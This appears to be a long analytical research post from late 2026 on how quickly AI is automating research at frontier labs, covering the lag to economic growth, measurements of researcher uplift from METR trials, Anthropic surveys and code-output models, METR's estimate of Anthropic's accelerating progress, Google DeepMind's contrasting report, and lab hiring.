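Once a lab has a SAR, AI still has to become good at many other jobs, and enough firms have to start using it, before national output grows noticeably faster.

Most forecasters who expect a SAR soon think that AI would become good at other jobs within months or a few years of its arrival. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 appears three months after Agent-4. In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues consider a gap of less than a year quite likely. Patel gives AI until 2030 to match the best experts in every field. These forecasts imply a gap of three months to about three years.

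Firms have historically taken much longer to adopt a new technology, about 40 years in the case of electricity in factories. But growth can rise visibly while most firms are still waiting. Suppose TED-AI makes each firm that adopts it 20 percent more productive. If firms producing 5 percent of GDP adopt it each year, they add

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or one percentage point,

to annual growth. At that rate, it would take 20 years for every firm to adopt it, but the acceleration would appear in the first year.

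Adoption usually begins more slowly than that, because firms run trials first. TED-AI could shorten the wait by writing the software that connects it to a firm's systems and by redesigning the work around it. It would still need regulatory approval, and physical jobs would require building robots. One to three years seems a reasonable guess for the time between the arrival of a TED-AI and a rise of one percentage point in national productivity growth.

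Adding that to the gap between a SAR and a TED-AI gives a total lag of roughly one to six years. The weak claim that the economy follows within a year or two is therefore plausible, but it holds only if both steps go quickly.

The lag could also disappear, depending on when a SAR arrives. It would be longest if a SAR arrives in 2027, when few firms will have reorganised around the AI they already have. If a SAR takes until the mid-2030s, weaker models will have had most of a decade to spread, and broad economic gains could well come first.

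### Whether investors would force AI into the economy sooner

Labs need more money than their customers provide. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far". Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier. This pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time, to about −$5.9 billion. Sekhon warned of an "air pocket" in which companies spend the money but the revenue never arrives.

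If investors lost patience, labs would have to sell AI more widely or buy fewer chips. More sales would bring economic gains forward, and fewer chips would delay automated research, so either would shorten the lag. But investors may be willing to wait because they expect AI to improve itself. According to The Next Web, Sekhon said recursive self-improvement was becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI. A lab can also sell a weaker model and keep its best one private, as OpenBrain does.

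Pressure from investors is unlikely to matter much if a SAR arrives in 2027, because labs have already bought or ordered many of the chips they would use. It matters more if research takes longer to automate. In December 2025 the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put frontier AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach about $1.4 trillion by the end of 2028, more than 4 percent of US GDP, though some of the customers would be abroad. Firms are unlikely to keep paying that much unless AI saves or earns them at least as much. If revenue grows that fast and no lab has a SAR by 2029, broad economic gains will probably have come first.

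## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers at the labs

Many forecasts of automated research start from researcher uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's own staff. Published figures for programmers and researchers range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Some of that spread reflects real change, because the figures cover models from early 2025 to October 2026. Much of the rest arises because people use "uplift" to mean different quantities.

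### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI tools that METR ran with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

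Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer with AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. The developers' error is still relevant because most later estimates depend on what people believe. The developers thought tasks took 20 percent less time with AI, which implies an uplift of 1.25. The measured uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5.

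METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the original group's time by 18 percent and the new group's by 4 percent, uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these figures too low because the developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

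A trial can greatly underestimate uplift if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total work from 40 hours to 22, an uplift of about 1.8. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the trial would show no uplift.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the correction raises the overall speed-up from 6 percent to about 20 percent. But no adjustment can recover tasks that nobody submitted. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

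METR has since tried a design in which participants can't choose their tasks and nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

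That is the gain from using a newer model instead of Opus 4.6, so the gain over using no AI should be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. But the task had a clear score, and AI does best on such tasks.

A natural experiment found much less benefit from a better model. A US export-control order cut developers off from Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July 2026, and most went back to Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, the amount of work they merged into their projects barely changed. Starting to use a coding agent at all had made a much bigger difference.

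Both results may be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers lost less than the full difference METR measured. Someone also usually has to review code before it is merged, and reviewers don't have more time when the model improves.

### Surveys of lab staff

Self-reported gains at Anthropic rose from about 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The fourfold figure comes from the March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. By autumn the figure was about 12 times. *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, attributes this figure to staff who had tried an internal model that finished training in October.

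The starting point of this rise is uncertain. In an earlier Anthropic study, staff reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work and being 50 percent more productive. The LessWrong user wunan cites an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. These surveys covered different people, so combining them into one trend is risky. If uplift started at 1.25x, the part above 1x grew twelvefold, but if it started at 1.5x, that part grew only sixfold.

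Overconfidence alone can't easily explain the rise, because staff's overestimates would have had to grow a lot to account for most of it. If staff had always overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, their true uplift would still have more than tripled as the reported figure rose from 1.25 to 4.

In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a different staff survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic used their answers to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50 percent.

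Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR thought such follow-ups could pressure people to lower their estimates. In its original review, METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

These flaws would mostly make AI look less capable, while the errors in productivity surveys probably make it look more useful. METR's wider objection, that its trials had shown people are bad at judging AI's effect on their own work, applies to both kinds of survey.

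#### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR also ran its own survey of 349 technical workers, most of them outside the frontier labs. The median respondent said their work would have taken 3 times as long without AI (METR, 2026). METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

AI's effect on researchers' speed differs from its effect on the value of their work, because people take on different tasks once they have AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of two days. The speed-up is large, but without AI the researcher would never have spent two days on the display. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value.

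Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else, and AI makes only the coding ten times as fast. The three measures then give very different answers:

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | The old week's work now takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours instead of 40 | 1.8 |
| New tasks | Without AI, the new week's work would take 200 + 20 = 220 hours instead of 40 | 5.5 |
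| Value | Ten times the code, with code and other work equally important in a Cobb-Douglas formula | 3.2 |

Like Greenblatt, METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys are thinking of their new tasks. Anthropic's March poll tried to prevent this by asking about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on regardless. But if coding had been half of that work, even instant code would only have doubled their speed. For a fourfold gain on old tasks, AI would also have to make the other half, such as reading, planning and meetings, at least twice as fast. For a twelvefold gain, that half would have to be at least six times as fast. Many staff were therefore probably counting some new work.

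In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic counts them among the jobs that its staff would not otherwise have done.

Records of people's work have the same problem as surveys. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent suggested that AI had cut the time needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The METR researcher who did the analysis thinks the true gains were substantially lower and treats the result as a soft upper bound.

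Even the value figures in METR's survey may be too high. Seven respondents reported a value of 10 times or more in at least two answers. METR could check the public output of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know the earlier trials well, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also over-represent people with strong views about AI.

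### Code output

The amount of code merged is a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but says the true productivity gain is almost certainly smaller. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much smaller.

Kwa (2026) treats research as a combination of coding and everything else:

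research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI, which he sets at one half. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. With any other elasticity, σ, researchers would also change how they divide their time. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, uplift U and the growth in code output M are

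U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)), and M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

Kwa sets M at 8 and solves for the other values.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5 percent | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.91 |
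| 3 | 4.2 times | 95 percent | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much, which frees many hours for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. The cancellation is almost exact only because 8 is close to e², or 7.39.

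The table also helps rule out the lowest elasticities. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, no tool could have more than doubled code output. Kwa finds it implausible that staff now spend only 3.5 percent of their time coding, and concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

The share of time spent coding, β, matters far more. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if it is 0.7. Narayanan's estimate that coding was about a third of software engineering would give an uplift of about 2. Kwa says he is very unsure of the value, and Anthropic could narrow it down by publishing how its staff spent their time before they had AI.

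#### What the extra code is worth

AI probably speeds up work on routine code more than work on the more important code that expensive experiments depend on. When Kwa allows for this, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa uses a rough middle value of 1.83, which cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times. Newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of the later increase should be real.

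Some of the new code may do new things that have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. Researchers may also write more code than they should because writing it with AI is fun. Kwa's formulas assume that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, so the formulas would treat wasted effort as progress.

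The estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic has some evidence that AI can help with research decisions. It asked Claude Mythos Preview what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. AI that can't tell these situations apart would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

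Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely. Some of his colleagues disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5 times than to 8. Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

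### Lists of research tasks

Another approach is to list everything researchers do and record how much of each task AI has taken over. Anthropic has charted its own research tasks by level of automation. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

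Outsiders have less information. The O\*NET survey describes the work of computer scientists in broad terms, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list for AI labs, with over sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers operations, such as watching training runs for faults and keeping large groups of chips working.

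Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task from a general request. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI presents its list of tasks as a first attempt. Some tasks may disappear instead of being automated, since AI systems doing research might not need to write each other memos.

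A list like this shows where people are still needed, but the average rating isn't enough to calculate uplift. Suppose AI fully automates 55 of 60 tasks, and the other five used to take half of everyone's time. People would then do their old work only twice as fast. Calculating uplift also requires the hours people spent on each task before they had AI.

Anthropic has attempted something similar for science as a whole. According to 新智元, its researchers divided science into 7,262 tasks in 34 fields, matched them to more than 200,000 conversations with Claude, and surveyed 528 academics. They estimated that AI, if fully used, could take over 27 to 52 percent of the working hours in a new study, with a median of 38 percent. At the median, the same work would go 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.62). Anthropic's estimate for computer science is 1.96 times.

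These figures describe what today's AI could do for ordinary scientists, who may use it less than lab staff do, but they are still a useful check on the surveys. For a lab's researchers to do their old work 12 times as fast, AI would have to cut the hours that work takes by about 92 percent.

### Comparing estimates of the same quantity

The estimates for early 2026 agree fairly well once the ones for speed are separated from the ones for value.

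| Estimate | People and date | Speed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's transcripts | 7 METR staff, January | 1.5 to 13 | |
| METR's survey | 349 technical workers, March | 3 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Anthropic's poll | 130 research staff, March | 4 | |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Anthropic staff, April | | 1.55 |
| Kwa's central estimate | Anthropic staff, second quarter | | 2.5 |
| Kwa's formula with Rush's discounts | Anthropic staff, second quarter | | 1.6 |

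In METR's survey, the reported gain in speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the reported gains in value. If Anthropic's staff were also reporting speed, dividing their answer of 4 by those ratios gives a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value. Kwa's estimate is within that range, although he based it on lines of code rather than opinions.

Greenblatt's lower estimate fits if people also overestimate how much AI helps them. Dividing by a further 1.5, the size of the error in METR's first trial, gives 1.2 to 1.8. Kwa thinks that error came partly from the developers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The disagreement about early 2026 is therefore mostly about whether uplift was nearer 1.5 or 2.5, a much narrower gap than the one between METR's trials and Anthropic's surveys.

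METR's second trial gave lower figures, but it mostly covered work that open-source developers did in late 2025 with weaker models. The developers also withheld from the trial many of the tasks on which AI would have helped them most.

The twelvefold figure from autumn 2026 is harder to check because nobody has published a matching estimate based on code. The same division for speed and value reduces it to roughly 6 to 8. That is within the range of 4 to 9 that Cotra derived from the improvement in Anthropic's models, before she allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Her method doesn't use staff opinions, so the match is some evidence that uplift rose sharply during 2026, though both ranges are wide. Dividing by 1.5 again, in case staff still overestimate as badly as the developers did in 2025, leaves about 4 to 5. That is at least the level that Greenblatt said in April would radically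 shorten his timelines.

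## Whether AI capabilities at the labs are improving faster

Faster researchers don't necessarily build better models sooner, so a more direct test is whether the models are improving faster. In autumn 2026, the evidence on two leading labs seemed to conflict. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to, while Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its own research.

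### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

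METR used Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to test those models itself. METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which places the unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's score on the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though this estimate varies a good deal with the method.

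| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

Mowshowitz writes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in an earlier system card, to 1.9. These newer internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace, as one could from the public models alone.

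METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It is therefore unlikely that METR's expectations led it to see a doubling in ambiguous data.

The lower figure for all developers is harder to dismiss. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier models, which would make part of the later rise a correction and 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to progress. In that case, 1.9 could still be right.

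### What an index point measures

No single benchmark can track models for several years, because models outgrow the old tests and at first fail the new ones. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It uses the values that best fit all the known scores under this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

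Here s describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both.

Epoch AI set the size of a point by convention, with 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Those models came out about 14 months apart, so a point represented about three weeks of progress in that period. Anthropic's version gives similar results. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months later, scores 140. In April 2026 Anthropic put its earlier pace at about 15.5 points a year. A pace 1.9 times as fast would be about 29 points a year.

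Renumbering the whole scale would not change the ratio of 1.9, because both rates would change by the same factor. The ratio would be misleading if gaining a point near the top of the scale took less progress than gaining one lower down, and the formula can't rule that out.

Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models already score close to 100 percent, make the index less precise. If s is 0.1, one extra percentage point raises the estimated ability of a model that scores 50 percent by about 0.4 points. For a model that scores 98 percent, it raises it by about 7 points, or more than five months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. A few wrongly marked answers could shift the estimate that much. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. This mostly affects the newest models, and the estimate of acceleration depends on those.

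Saturation could bias the result in either direction. If errors in the answer key keep every model from scoring above 98 percent, the index will miss real progress. If a lab has trained its model on material much like the last few hard questions, the index will show progress that does not carry over to other work.

#### The baseline

METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15.5, the current pace of about 29 would be only 1.5 times normal, close to the estimate for all developers.

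However, the baseline period was fast compared with the industry's longer history. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best public score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, a month after METR's baseline starts. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. The pace of progress has therefore nearly doubled before, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research.

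Epoch AI did not find the earlier acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Labs have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may be why progress there stayed steady. A rising index may therefore partly reflect improvement in the skills labs have chosen to train.

The estimate also depends on where the old trend ends. In April, Anthropic fitted two lines to its scores up to Mythos Preview. The pace rose by a factor of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend. One strong model can dominate a trend based on a few months of data. METR's estimate is more reliable because it used a full year of data and more models.

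### The cause, and the evidence Anthropic withheld

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The estimate does not apply to all the extra progress since October 2025. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025. In April, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains in Mythos Preview and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI.

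If METR is right, most of AI's contribution has come from helping people. METR reports that AI working on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

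Readers can use the AECI results to judge, at least roughly, METR's claim that progress has sped up. But Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI, so readers have to trust METR on the 80 percent figure. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain about it.

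Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have helped show whether capabilities research had received more chips, which is Tadepalli's alternative explanation for part of the speed-up.

METR disclosed some reasons to doubt its independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could later lose access to AI companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations. The 80 percent figure would be much more credible if a second team independently reached a similar one from the same evidence, even if that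 evidence stayed secret.

### METR's review of the August risk report

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the assessment and shows how much a company's wording can matter. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as an early warning.

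METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly have passed 2 already. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

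An estimate of 1.97 can't establish that the true value is below 2 when its uncertainty is many times larger than the 0.03 gap. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it hid how close to 2 the company thought it was.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

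### Training compute and OpenAI's figures

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave that view some support on 4 December. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the dominant source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, roughly what 30,000 H100 chips could do in three months. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used for Claude models.

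The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. But "most" allows for exceptions, and another user replied that Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, probably used more. These models are among those that stand out most in the index, so Kaplan's statement does not rule out that unusually large training runs caused part of the jump. METR saw the company's compute records, but readers can't.

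If algorithms supply more of the progress than forecasters assumed, they don't have to speed up as much to double the overall pace. For example, they would have to improve three times as fast if they supply half of progress, but only 2.25 times as fast if they supply four fifths. A higher share would therefore mean that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers by less than calculations based on the lower share imply.

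Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because labs also need compute to find better algorithms.

#### What OpenAI has published

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who in November published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

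Loss gives a consistent record over several years, but it misses improvements from later training. oaoage lists Kaplan's examples from OpenAI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI, a gap equal to about 17 months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If AI were helping OpenAI mainly to improve reinforcement learning, the company's progress could double without any change in its loss trend.

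Labs can also shift the number by changing their mix of training data or the format of the test. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the figures fall but not the figures themselves. OpenAI's curve therefore helps track one part of its training, but it can't confirm or refute an acceleration like the one METR found.

OpenAI has also released the data on its own work that Naam compared with benchmark projections, but the data show how its models perform on daily tasks, not how fast its research is moving. METR and Redwood Research also worked inside OpenAI for three weeks. Bot Mutiny describes that exercise as a test of how well the company monitors its internal AI agents, and the exercise did not measure the pace of progress.

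### Google DeepMind's result

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

Google's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater investment in its organisation, not to help from AI.

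The lack of acceleration is striking because AI already wrote most of the code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI produced over 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

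In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress and faster releases. That sounds like a reversal of the October report, but the term is broad. The News International describes it as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve the next systems, which can happen while people remain in charge of nearly every change. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean that the models are improving faster.

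Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a later period. Much of the shift to AI-written code happened between April and September, so a model released in October could have benefited from only part of it. If the effect on research took a few more months to appear, both the report and the interview could be accurate. In that case, the capabilities index should start to rise faster, by more than additional computing power would explain.

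Incentives may explain some of the difference in tone. In a safety report, self-improvement is a danger to rule out, while Sekhon, the lab's strategy chief, has described it as a key part of the case for investing in AI. The October finding deserves more weight than the interview because Google supported it with figures, though the company was assessing itself.

### Reconciling the two labs

AI writes about 80 percent of the code at Anthropic and over 75 percent at Google, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast a lab is improving its models. If the labs really have diverged, the cause must be something else, perhaps how well AI chooses and interprets experiments or how much work it can finish without correction.

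Anthropic may be ahead of Google. METR's figures include models that Anthropic had not released, and its staff were using one that finished training only in October. If Google's internal models were several months behind in usefulness for research, Google could report no acceleration now and see one in 2027.

However, a real difference this large should have shown up in the models. Suppose both labs started with equally capable models and were improving at 15.5 points a year, and then only Anthropic sped up to 29. After a year, Anthropic would be almost 14 points ahead, nearly the distance between GPT-4o and o1. Yet Google's public models have caught up, as Tadepalli pointed out. Anthropic could be keeping its lead private, but only by holding back most of a year's progress.

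Google could instead have kept up by spending more. Its parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and Google attributed Argon's high score partly to more computing power. An index can't separate progress due to more chips from progress due to AI's help, so Google keeping up is only weak evidence against a large effect from AI at Anthropic. Still, any rise due to more chips would show up in Google's index, which had been steady until Argon.

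The labs' results may also be closer than they look. METR judges that Anthropic's doubling in the pace of progress could be a speedup of as little as 1.3 times, and Google's finding of no "significant" acceleration doesn't rule out a modest one. If AI had made progress 1.3 times as fast at Anthropic and 1.1 times as fast at Google, neither company's data would be very surprising.

The most likely explanation combines these. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, since METR's estimates stay above 1 under every analysis it tried. But the figure for all developers and Google's ability to keep up both suggest that the increase is somewhat below double. AI probably caused a good part of the speedup, though the public evidence for its role is much weaker. Google's experience shows that a lab can have AI do most of its coding and still see little change in how fast its models improve, at least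 for the first several months.

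## What hiring and pay at AI labs reveal

Most measurements of how much AI speeds up research come from the labs or depend on their cooperation. Sceptics therefore point to hiring, which is too expensive for labs to do just for show. Managers know better than outsiders what their models can do, and they still pay very large sums for researchers. The sceptics argue that much of that money would be wasted if AI were about to replace those researchers.

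### What labs spend on people and chips

The largest known offers came in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, received a package worth about $250 million over four years. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division but spared the group with its newest recruits, which suggests that high pay for a few researchers can coexist with falling demand for other staff.

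Anthropic had to disclose its staff numbers and costs when it filed to go public. It grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or roughly 2.7-fold a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It grew faster when it was smaller. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic went from 85 people to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI went from 375 to 770.

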